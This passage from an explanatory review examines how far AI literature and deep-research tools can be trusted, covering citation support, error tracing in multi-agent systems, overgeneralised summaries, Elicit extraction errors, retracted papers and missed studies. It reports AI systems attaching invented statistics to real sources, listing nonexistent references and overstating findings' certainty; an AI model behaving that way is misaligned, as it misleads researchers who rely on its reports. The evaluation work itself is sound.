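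*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, counts a citation as precise if it supports some of the claim's key points. Costa's paper supports half of claim 3, so precision would rise to 4/6, or 67%. If claims 4 and 5 were in the same passage, Onweller and colleagues would apply the Brandt citation to both, which would lower the score to 3/7, or 43%. DeepTRACE counts a claim as supported if any listed source supports it, and by that standard 80% of the claims have support.

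Chaganti also reports "citation precision", the share of cited papers that appear in the reference list of a particular published article. This score doesn't depend on the content of the claims, so the nap report would score 100% if the article cited Adler, Bianchi, Costa and Brandt.

The studies also asked different questions and compared claims with different texts. Asai and colleagues checked OpenScholar's claims against the passages it had retrieved, while DeepTRACE used whole web pages. The studies used different judges too, which alone can change the result. Comparisons within one study are safer because the same method is applied to every system, although it may not affect them all equally. For example, Onweller and colleagues' pairing rule would lower the score of a tool that writes long passages with one citation at the end more than it would lower the scores of others.

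If a researcher knows nothing else about a citation from a web-based deep-research tool, it seems reasonable to start by assuming that the chance it supports its claim is somewhere between 50% and 80%. The median score is 54% among the 11 commercial models in *Cited but Not Verified* and 62% among the five deep-research modes in DeepTRACE, but some of the scoring was harsh. She can be much more confident that the cited work exists. The evidence is thinner for dedicated academic tools, because the scores for OpenScholar and PaperQA2 describe models from 2024.

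### Where the errors enter

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the way information passes between the programs, or agents, in a deep-research system to a game of telephone. To find where errors start, they tested each agent only against the material it had received. If a researcher agent faithfully repeats a search agent's mistake, they attribute the mistake only to the search agent.

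The study covered three open systems that led a public ranking in May 2026, using 20 questions and up to ten sentences per system for each question. GPT-5 mini judged the sentences. It gave the same verdict as human annotators on 76% of a 50-sentence sample, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. In Nvidia's AI-Q, GPT-5.2 plans and assembles the report, and a much smaller model writes the research notes. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 for the final assembly and smaller versions of GPT-5 for the earlier steps. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout.

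| Share of sampled outputs with a mistake | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of one document | none made | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of all the documents from one search | 62.0% | none made | none made |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | none made | 61.6% | none made |
| Final assembly | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

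The agents did well when they worked on one document at a time, and most problems began when they had to combine several. Model quality also matters. TrajectoryKit and MS-Agent summarise single pages in much the same way, but the error rate in TrajectoryKit's summaries was about 16 times that in MS-Agent's.

Hirsch and colleagues sort the mistakes into four types. A *hallucination* is a sentence that the agent's input doesn't fully support. In *uncited input reliance*, the sentence matches input that had no source. In *uncited output*, the input had a source and the agent dropped it. For example, one AI-Q report described Berkshire Hathaway's plan to keep its major holdings without citing the 1992 shareholder letter, which the research note had cited. *Insufficient citations* means that the sentence has a citation but needs another. One research note cited a press release for a billion-dollar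 investment by the accounting firm PwC and added that this was about 0.5% of annual fee income. The percentage came from other documents, which the note didn't cite.

A reader who finds that a cited page doesn't contain the claim can't tell why. The claim may be a hallucination, possibly with no evidence for it anywhere, or the citations may be insufficient, with the evidence in another document the system read. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports and about 11% in MS-Agent's, but 95% in TrajectoryKit's, where the final agent often attached an invented precise statistic to a real source. So an unsupported claim from a system built on a strong model is more likely to have some basis in what the system read.

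In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report were traced to the orchestrator, the agent that assembles it, although the orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the researcher agent. This is partly because much of what the researcher agent writes never reaches the final report. It is also because the tracing method works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first agent whose sentence fails, so a mistake by the orchestrator can hide an earlier one in the same sentence. The orchestrator's share of errors was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit.

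Some early errors do reach the reader. In one case, AI-Q's search tool summarised several articles about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment to share tracking data, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher agent repeated this claim in its note and cited the articles' URLs. The orchestrator then summarised the note accurately and kept the citations, so the reader received a false claim with links to genuine articles on the right subject. Checking the orchestrator's sentence against its notes would not have revealed the error.

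### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator excerpts from the cited pages instead of the error-prone research notes. In the other, they added a sentence telling it not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Excerpts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
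| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points and left the overall quality score almost the same. The standard errors on recall are 3 to 4 points, so 50 questions aren't enough to be sure of the size of the gain. Using excerpts improved precision by 6.5 points, a somewhat firmer result that fits the finding that single-document excerpts are the most reliable material in the system.

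After the orchestrator was told to rely on cited material, its share of the remaining errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher agent's share rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. This instruction can't help when the citation in the research note is wrong.

The original AI-Q also shows why a reader needs both scores. Nearly nine in ten of its citations passed the precision test, but more than a third of the claims that needed support didn't have it. Someone who checked only the visible citations would have overrated the report.

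### Correct citations that the model may not have used

A citation can be correct and still not show where the claim came from. One AI-Q report cited a Japanese study of how much consumers would pay for safer food. Parts of the sentence had no support in the material the orchestrator had received, although the study discusses some of those points. Hirsch and colleagues think the model may already have had this information, presumably from its training. They count the sentence as a hallucination because they compared it with the orchestrator's input. Checking it against the cited study would have confirmed the points that the study discusses.

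AI-Q makes this easier by giving the orchestrator a list of verified web addresses and page titles, which lets it cite a page after seeing only the title. OpenScholar's last step, which adds missing citations to finished sentences, carries the same risk but improves the scores. When Asai and colleagues removed this step, the GPT-4o version's F1 score fell from 39.5 to 30.6. Precision and recall compare only the finished sentence with its source, so a good match counts even if the system found the source after writing the sentence.

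For a single claim this may not matter much, since the paper does support it. It matters more when a researcher wants to know what the literature as a whole found. Suppose a model learned in training that naps improve memory, writes that sentence, and then searches for a paper to cite. It cites one study that supports the claim, though four others contradict it. The citation would pass any support check, even though the model wrote the sentence without considering the four contrary studies. Hirsch and colleagues could spot the Japanese example because they had a log of what each agent received, which users of commercial tools usually lack.

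## Does the summary keep the limits of the studies it reports?

Language models often lose a study's limits when they summarise it. They tend to make findings sound broader and more certain than the paper did, and telling them to be accurate doesn't reliably stop this. Most of the details they include are correct, but they leave out many others, including some that determine how far a finding applies.

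### How a finding loses its limits

Take Ferreira (2020), the invented study of 24 retired night-shift workers. Suppose those who napped for 30 minutes remembered 1.8 more words from a 20-word list than those who rested. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.1 to 3.5 words. An AI synthesis then says this:

| Sentence in the synthesis | What it leaves out |
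|---|---|
| 1. Napping improves memory in older adults. | Ferreira tested only retired night-shift workers after a bad night, and only on word recall. |
| 2. A nap adds nearly two words to recall. | The true gain could be close to zero. |
| 3. The benefit comes from making up for lost sleep. | Ferreira wrote that this "may" be the reason. |
| 4. Older adults should therefore nap in the afternoon. | Ferreira made no recommendation. |
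| 5. Gupta (2022) found no benefit, so the evidence is evenly divided. | Gupta tested 900 people. |

In the example, both papers are real and on the right subject. Sentence 1 would fail a strict citation check but might pass a lenient one because Ferreira did find better recall in older people.

In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) treat the conditions under which a finding holds as part of the finding, so removing them produces a different claim. How much this matters depends on how the summary is used. Sentence 1 is good enough for deciding whether to read Ferreira's paper, but it becomes a problem if the researcher saves it and pastes it into a grant proposal a year later. Spitale and Germani expect this to happen often, but say nobody has yet tracked a machine-written summary from its first use to its last.

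### Peters and Chin-Yee's 4,900 summaries

The best-known evidence comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 covered abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 covered full medical articles.

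The researchers looked for three kinds of broad claim. A generic claim describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim implies that a past result still holds beyond the people studied. An action-guiding claim recommends something. The researchers coded a text as generalised if its conclusions contained any of these, and as restricted otherwise. Two of them coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where each text came from, checked 100 with good agreement. They assessed only whether the original had made a broader claim, not whether the claim was true.

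Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts contained many more.

| Model | Generalised summaries out of 100, simple request | Generalised summaries out of 100, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The study's most quoted result is that LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. That range is what remains after subtracting the 20 generalised abstracts. The Claude models didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries, twice as many as the abstracts.

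Across the models that received both prompts, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. Asking the model to work step by step made no significant difference.

They also compared summaries of 100 full articles with expert summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries contained generalised conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The difference in how often such conclusions appeared is smaller than that ratio. If a third of the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, about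 71% of the models' summaries would have, roughly twice the rate.

### How much of this is verb tense?

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study measured changes in wording, not bad inferences. Abstracts are unusually cautious, and readers may want a summary to explain what a result means.

The study's breakdown for its four oldest models supports part of this criticism. For every model and prompt, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that moved from past to present tense. A change of tense therefore seems to have been enough for a summary to count as overgeneralised. One published example would mislead few readers, because DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about obesity surgery and cancer but kept the patient group and the comparison with no surgery.

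Other examples are worse. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the duration and the comparison. The study of AI summaries is good evidence that models broaden the claims they summarise, but the share of summaries that would mislead a scientist is probably well below the reported 26% to 73%.

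### Do newer models still do it?

Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and didn't reliably see the same broadening. But this was an informal test on one article.

A larger study of newer models measured certainty instead of scope. In Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, models rewrote sentences that reported scientific findings, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. The judge agreed with the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did. When the models had to rewrite 397 findings as newspaper reports, the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies were:

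| Model | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so a reader can't correct for the problem by trusting every synthesis a little less. Newspaper style also encourages confident wording. In a test closer to literature synthesis, five smaller models summarised, paraphrased or simplified 500 whole abstracts. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the findings, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues haven't yet validated this version of the test against human judgements.

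The two studies disagree about whether setting a model's temperature to 0, which makes its output least random, reduces distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at that setting, but Belem and colleagues found more distortion. Belem and colleagues' most detailed instructions, which included an explicit request to preserve certainty, reduced distorted paraphrases from 51% to 40%. Increases in certainty also no longer outnumbered decreases, but a reader still wouldn't know which paraphrases were distorted.

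Tools that search the literature have the same problem. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four freely downloadable models on 65 clinical questions and let them search for abstracts. The reference answers came from Cochrane reviews, systematic reviews of medical evidence that rate the certainty of each conclusion. For a low-certainty finding, a good answer would say that a treatment "may" help. Depending on the model, the wording didn't match the review's certainty in 19% to 33% of runs, and 78% of the mismatched answers were too strong. The test was fairly easy because the models' searches could find the Cochrane reviews. A language model graded the answers against criteria that doctors hadn't finished checking, though a second model's grades gave the same result for wording.

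A preference for generic claims may be one reason AI summaries leave out a study's limits. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated generic scientific claims more highly than laypeople and experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science while people disliked them.

Models from 2026 therefore still state findings more or less strongly than the studies do, usually more, by an amount that varies by model and task. None of these studies repeated the 2025 coding of scope, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current tools.

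### When every study counts the same

A synthesis can describe each paper accurately and still mislead by giving them equal weight, as in sentence 5 of the nap example. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM the full text of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Experts had already established that 18 of the articles discussed it in substance and 84 mentioned it only in passing. Each tool identified all 18, but also classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. As a result, only about 21% to 35% of the articles a tool classed as substantial discussed the Spanish plume in substance.

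The problem is easiest to see in the Consensus Meter, a coloured bar that shows how many papers answer a question with "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". In McGill University's 2025 test, *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, the bar for "Can ivermectin treat cancer?" leaned towards yes, while the text beside it said there wasn't enough evidence in humans. Suppose seven studies find that a drug shrinks tumours in mice, and three trials find that it does nothing for patients. Counting papers would give 70% "yes", even though the drug failed in every trial on patients.

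Consensus tallies the papers that support each answer to a question. *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (Tay, 2025) explains that researchers who write systematic reviews call this vote counting and largely abandoned it decades ago. A study of 50 people counts as much as a study of 5,000, and a tiny effect as much as a large one. Studies that find nothing are also less likely to be published, so they are undercounted. When Tay asked whether chess lessons improve children's school results, 41% of papers were counted as "yes" and 24% as "no". But the display also gives some information about study quality, from which a user could have seen that none of the "yes" papers was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, and that the stronger designs leaned towards "no".

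### Are the extracted details right?

Many tools also fill in tables with each study's sample size, intervention and results. Two evaluations of Elicit suggest that it rarely gets these details wrong but often leaves things out.

Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared how Elicit and trained reviewers extracted seven kinds of information from 20 randomised trials. In 29.3% of the 140 comparisons, Elicit gave correct information that the reviewers had omitted, and in 20.7% it matched them. In 45.7% it was partly right but missed something important, and in 4.3% it gave different or wrong information. It did best on study design and worst on the effects of the treatment, where 95% of its entries were incomplete. Some of these gaps may only reflect different choices about what to include. The test dates from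 2024, and Elicit has since added features such as extraction from tables.

Gawelczyk, Chycki and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, used Elicit for the first draft of their data and published the errors they found. Two reviewers checked 325 entries against the original papers and found three mistakes:

- Elicit reported the number of people in one group as the total for the whole trial.
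- It gave the lower end of a confidence interval as the estimated effect.
- It copied a measurement from before the diet instead of the one from after it.

Elicit's three mistakes amount to an error rate of only 0.9%, because it filled in about 22 entries per study. But they affected three of the 15 sets of study data, or one in five. The reviewers were also checking a draft, so they may have overlooked errors more easily than if they had extracted the data from scratch.

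The two results are compatible because Gawelczyk and colleagues counted wrong values and Bianchi and colleagues mostly found missing information. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* reports a similar pattern for cancer research. Invented details were rare and omissions were more common, though most were differences of emphasis.

### What abstracts leave out

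Paywalls often limit a tool to the abstract. Some tools use only abstracts even when the full paper is free, as Consensus did in Quick mode when McGill University tested it.

Abstracts often state results more confidently than the rest of the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the discussion section stated the result less strongly than the abstract did. All the journals came from one publisher, and the ratings from one model, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other fields. But a summary that accurately reflects an abstract can still overstate the paper's findings.

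Abstracts can also omit harms. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* examined 160 trials and found that 90% of the abstracts didn't mention adverse events. A model given only an abstract can't report side effects that appear only in the full text, whatever its instructions. Giving the model only part of the abstract is riskier still. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* describes cancer trials that models correctly classified as negative when given the title and abstract, but misclassified as positive when given only the abstract's conclusions.

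Giving a model the full text only partly solves the problem. When Peters and Chin-Yee gave models full articles, caveats included, the odds of a generalised conclusion were still 6.7 times as high in the summaries as in the articles.

### Retracted papers

A retracted paper's findings may no longer be reliable evidence, even if a tool's stored copy of the paper hasn't changed. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* searched three tools for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025.

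SciSpace didn't warn that the paper had been retracted, and it offered what appeared to be the original PDF. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the paper had been retracted, it answered that the paper didn't discuss this. Consensus gave no warning either, but it linked to the publisher's page, which had one. Elicit's summary didn't mention the retraction, although its copy of the text and the PDF were both marked as retracted. This test covered one paper in 2025, and the tools may have improved since. Still, a reader shouldn't take the absence of a warning as evidence that a paper hasn't been retracted.

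### Which errors can a reader notice?

Some of these errors leave signs in the synthesis, and public records can settle others without the full paper.

| Error | Sign in the synthesis | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is too broad | It gives advice, or names no population, dose or duration | The abstract often gives these details |
| The claim is too certain | Usually none, since firm wording may be justified | The paper's discussion section |
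| Weak studies count as much as strong ones | It counts papers without giving their size or design, or the count contradicts the text | The abstracts usually give size and design |
| A number is wrong | Usually none, unless it conflicts with another number | The paper's results |
| Harms are missing | It mentions only benefits | The full paper |
| The paper is retracted | Often none | PubMed or the Retraction Watch Database |

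A missing detail is only a warning sign, because the paper may have studied a population broad enough to justify a broad claim. Cautious wording doesn't prove accuracy either, since Peters and Chin-Yee found that overgeneralised summaries often contained words such as "may" and "suggests". For example, "Napping may improve memory in older adults" is cautious but still omits the night-shift workers.

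## Which relevant papers are left out?

AI tools tend to miss papers behind paywalls, and there is some evidence that they favour recent and highly cited work. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, they found fewer than half of the papers that careful human searches had found, although two tools found about 80% once they could use a university's subscriptions.

The finished text doesn't show which relevant papers are missing. Suppose 20 trials have tested whether naps improve memory in older adults, and eight found a benefit. A tool finds ten of the 20, including seven that found a benefit and three that didn't. It describes all ten correctly and concludes that 70% of trials found a benefit, when the true figure is 40%. A researcher could check every citation without finding a mistake. Another tool might also find ten trials, but four with a benefit and six without, and its report would give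 the correct figure. The size of the error therefore depends on which papers are missing as well as how many.

### How to measure what a search missed

Librarians measure a search by its sensitivity and precision. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of all relevant papers that the search found. Precision is the share of the papers it returned that are relevant. (Citation precision is a different measure, based on whether a cited paper supports its claim.) If a tool returns 25 papers and 10 of them are among the 20 nap trials, its sensitivity is 10/20, or 50%, and its precision is 10/25, or 40%.

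Anyone can work out the precision by reading the 25 papers. Sensitivity is harder to work out because it requires a list of all the relevant papers, including those the tool missed. Evaluators usually take that list from a finished systematic review, for which reviewers searched several databases and screened every result against fixed criteria. The evaluators then give the tool the review's question and count how many of the included studies it finds.

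These lists also have gaps. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching, used only English search terms and couldn't obtain 527 of the 1,484 full texts it sought. It also couldn't show that these losses were unrelated to paywalls. If a tool misses the same papers as the review, comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

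An ordinary paper's reference list is a worse benchmark. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that authors systematically cite works for reasons other than topic, such as crediting software. A search for papers on the topic can't be expected to find those works.

### Elicit against four finished reviews

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested Elicit on the questions of four health reviews in February and March 2025. They used its paid systematic-review mode, which selects the 500 papers it ranks as most relevant and then screens them against a list of criteria. They adjusted the criteria to match the original review's. When Elicit proposed a study that the review lacked, they asked the review's authors whether it qualified and, if so, added it to the list of eligible studies.

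| Topic of the review | Eligible studies | Found by the original search | In Elicit's 500 | Left after Elicit's screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 58 | 56 | 27 | 16 |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes | 51 | 50 | 24 | 13 |
| Vasodilator drugs in fertility treatment | 52 | 48 | 40 | 36 |
| Breast reconstruction after mastectomy | 45 | 41 | 24 | 16 |

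Elicit's sensitivity averaged 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. The original searches averaged 94.5%, and systematic reviews normally aim for at least 90%. Lau and Golder suggest that Elicit did best on the fertility question because drug trials have clear-cut criteria, whereas public health questions are vaguer.

Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original searches had missed. Four were fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase, the two main medical databases, had indexed. Even the 94.5% is probably a little too high, because the list of eligible studies leaves out any that both Elicit and the original searches missed. Researchers can estimate how many such studies there are from how much the two sets of results overlap.

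Elicit missed 125 of the studies in the original reviews. Of these, 91 never reached its list of 500 papers. It found the other 34 but rejected them during screening, sometimes for vague reasons such as "uncertainty regarding specific age range". In one case it listed the same study twice, scored the copies 4.1 and 4.8, and accepted only the second. If a researcher had screened the 500 papers herself without making mistakes, the average sensitivity would have risen to about 56%.

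Lau and Golder were more impressed by Elicit's precision, which averaged 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original searches. But the two figures come from different stages. Elicit's is the share of eligible papers among those left after screening, while the original searches' is the share among all records before screening. Before screening, only 24 to 40 of each 500 Elicit papers were eligible, a precision of about 5% to 8%, which is similar to the original searches' average. The 41.8% is still useful because it means that about four in ten of the papers Elicit finally accepted belonged in the review.

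### ChatGPT on dental implants and heart failure

Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues ran a similar test in May 2025 (*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, 2025). They told ChatGPT's deep research to search PubMed for recent work on AI in dental implantology, and two reviewers searched PubMed with the same keywords. The reviewers found 23 eligible papers. ChatGPT found 11 of them, a sensitivity of 47.8%, and listed two more that don't exist. It took 19 minutes, while the reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

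ChatGPT's real sensitivity may have been lower than 47.8%. In its topic-by-topic results, the article names 17 papers that ChatGPT missed, but its totals imply only 12. The study also treated the manual search as complete, whereas Lau and Golder counted in Elicit's favor the eligible studies it found that the reviewers had missed. Still, 47.8% is an improvement on earlier tools. A 2025 systematic review cited by Bencze and colleagues found that AI searches missed a median of 91% of studies.

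Counting missing papers doesn't show whether they are landmark trials or minor ones. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* (Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the missing papers mattered. Four systematic reviews on a pacemaker treatment for heart failure had included 59 clinical studies. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5, with web search on, for the same number of studies on the same topics, and it found 25 of the 59.

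Three specialists, who didn't know where each paper came from, rated 18 of the 34 studies missing from ChatGPT's list as relevant and chose seven of them as key references. The other 16 omissions were therefore of limited importance. ChatGPT also offered 34 references that weren't in the reviews. The specialists rated 12 of these as relevant and chose seven as key, so the reviews had missed important papers too. Ten of ChatGPT's 59 references matched no real paper.

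### Five tools and 102 articles

The most recent test is by Al Kalbani and colleagues, who used the 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume" weather pattern. In July and August 2026 they asked five general-purpose tools to find every article containing that phrase. They then ran the two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, again with the same prompt after logging in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions. (A coding agent runs on the user's own computer and can work through her browser.)

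| Tool | Found without a library login | Found with a library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | not tested |

The first column isn't a strict ranking of the tools, because the researchers controlled login and browser settings only for the coding agents. Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. In these first searches, the five tools together named 57 of the 102 articles.

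This was a harder task than most researchers would set. Most of the articles use the phrase only in passing, often deep in the text, and someone learning about the Spanish plume could safely skip many of them. But the tools also missed many of the 18 articles that discuss the plume in substance; each found between four and 12. The test covered one topic, with one run per tool, and didn't include academic tools such as Elicit or Undermind.

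In the paired test, Codex found nearly twice as many articles with a login as without one, and Claude Code found five times as many. Logging in also got the agents past websites that had been blocking them, so the test can't separate the effect of subscriptions from the effect of no longer being blocked. Either way, a researcher with a university account has reason to log the agent in.

Al Kalbani and colleagues also checked Poe and Dryer's claim in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that AI-written reviews have a "missing middle". Poe and Dryer argued that the reviews cite a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s and many papers from the last few years, but little in between, because paywalls block the tools.

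The five tools found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. The corpus has only four articles from before 1995, too few to tell whether the tools favour classics. Paywalls seem to explain the gap between older and recent articles for Codex, which after login found 72% of those from before 2000 and 74% of those since 2020. They don't fully explain it for Claude Code, which after login still found only 39% of the older group, compared with 93% of the recent one.

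### Papers the tool can't reach

Gaps in a tool's index seem to explain only a small part of the omissions. Of the 91 studies that never reached Elicit's list of 500, 76 were in Semantic Scholar, the index it searched. Chaganti eliminated such gaps by putting every target paper into the collection that the small laptop model searched, but the model's reports still cited only about 40% of them. Letting the model read more of each paper didn't raise that figure.

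Whether a search finds a paper also depends on how much of its text is in the index. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. Some older papers are online only as scanned images, so a phrase search can't match their text. This is true of articles from before about 2005 in *Weather*, the journal with the most articles in the benchmark. The five tools found two of its 11 articles from that period, compared with seven of 11 in other journals. Users can't allow for such gaps unless the vendor discloses what its index contains.

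Paywalls exclude far more papers. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* that relying only on open-access papers, as their research agent does, leaves out about half of all publications, depending on the field. Most of the extra articles the coding agents got by logging in were on the publisher Wiley's website. Of the 62 articles there, Codex got 21 without logging in and 53 after, and Claude Code went from 12 to 53.

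AI tools can also fail to retrieve papers that people can read for free. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles until the researchers logged in. The website did not block Codex, which found eight of them without a login.

Even a tool that includes paywalled papers may search much less of their text. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2025) reports that Asta searches about 108 million abstracts but has full-text passages from only about 12 million papers, all of them open access. In a test of ten questions, Asta retrieved an average of about 249 full-text passages and 11 abstracts per question. A paywalled nap trial could be retrieved only through its abstract, while an open-access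 one could be retrieved through any of its paragraphs.

Models favour open-access work even when they aren't searching. Naser asked ten models for references from memory, and 77% to 92% of the references that proved real were open access, depending on the model, compared with about 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole. Naser attributes this to open papers being more common in the models' training data. These figures come from chatbots without search, so they shouldn't be applied to Elicit or Asta. But a model that helps choose search terms or judge relevance might introduce some of the same bias into a search.

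Language is the cause with the least evidence. None of the comparisons above set out to measure how many non-English papers the tools missed. Elicit does return some. Lau and Golder excluded three of the vaping reviews it proposed because they weren't available in English. If a tool and the systematic review used as its benchmark both search only in English, the tool could score 100% even if both had missed every trial published in Chinese.

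### Papers the tool passes over

After a search finds candidate papers, the tool ranks them and uses those near the top. Many rankings reward popularity. OpenScholar, for example, gives extra credit to highly cited papers. Semantic Scholar's developers, quoted by Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, say its search emphasises "highly-cited papers with recent publication dates". A new trial with a surprising result may have few citations and a title that doesn't closely match the question, so it could rank too low to be used.

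The models Naser tested strongly favored famous papers when they cited from memory. The real papers they named had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100. Part of this gap comes from the prompts, which asked for "influential" or "seminal" work.

Tools that search also favor well-cited papers, but less strongly. In the main part of the study by Di Febo and colleagues, the papers that ChatGPT-5 found with web search had a median of 130 citations, compared with 102 for Consensus, 97 for Elicit, 45 for Scite and 31 for PubMed. The specialists rated 90% of ChatGPT-5's papers as relevant, the highest share for any tool, so it may have found more highly cited papers partly because it found better ones.

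The evidence on Asta, which also searches, is mixed. In the first round of ten questions, all about how to measure research, 56 of its 262 references had more than 100 citations, but 28 had none, so Asta does cite obscure papers. Across all its users' questions, 55% of the works it has cited date from 2020 or later. We can't easily tell whether this is a bias or just reflects what people ask about without knowing what share of the relevant literature is that recent. The two sources that Asta cites most are arXiv, a free preprint archive, and the open-access journal *PLoS ONE*. That fits its reliance on open full texts, though arXiv accounts for only about 4% of its citations.

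Experiments give clearer evidence that popularity itself changes what models choose. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) had 1,000 AI agents choose from the titles and abstracts of 114 economics papers. Agents who could see what earlier agents had chosen covered 73 papers, while those who chose independently covered 90. In a second experiment, giving randomly selected papers five initial choices made later agents about 46 percentage points more likely to choose them. These agents were picking papers, not answering a research question, but showing citation counts to a synthesis tool's model could have a similar effect.

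Hiding the counts might not solve the problem. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models random panels of 30 papers drawn from a set of 120, without any search or information about which papers were popular. The models kept citing the same few papers and ignoring others, whatever the prompt. Eleven models from three developers largely favored the same papers, while human experts who worked with the same panels did not concentrate their citations to a similar degree. If this holds for literature tools, two tools built on different models could leave out the same papers, so their agreement would be weak evidence that nothing was missing.

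### Searches that stop too early

Every tool limits how many papers it considers. Elicit's review mode screened 500 papers, regardless of how many more might have been relevant. Asta retrieves at most 256 passages and 20 abstracts, then keeps the 50 most relevant passages for the answer. Outside limits can end a search sooner. Google Scholar cut Claude Code off after 15 results, and the subscriptions that Al Kalbani and colleagues used limited how much each deep-research product could search.

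Stopping after the first search misses an especially large share of the relevant papers. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* compared plain keyword searches with a system that also followed the citation links from the papers it found. The system that followed citations had about ten times the recall. A search for "nap" might never match a trial described as a study of "daytime sleep", but a paper that does match may well cite that trial.

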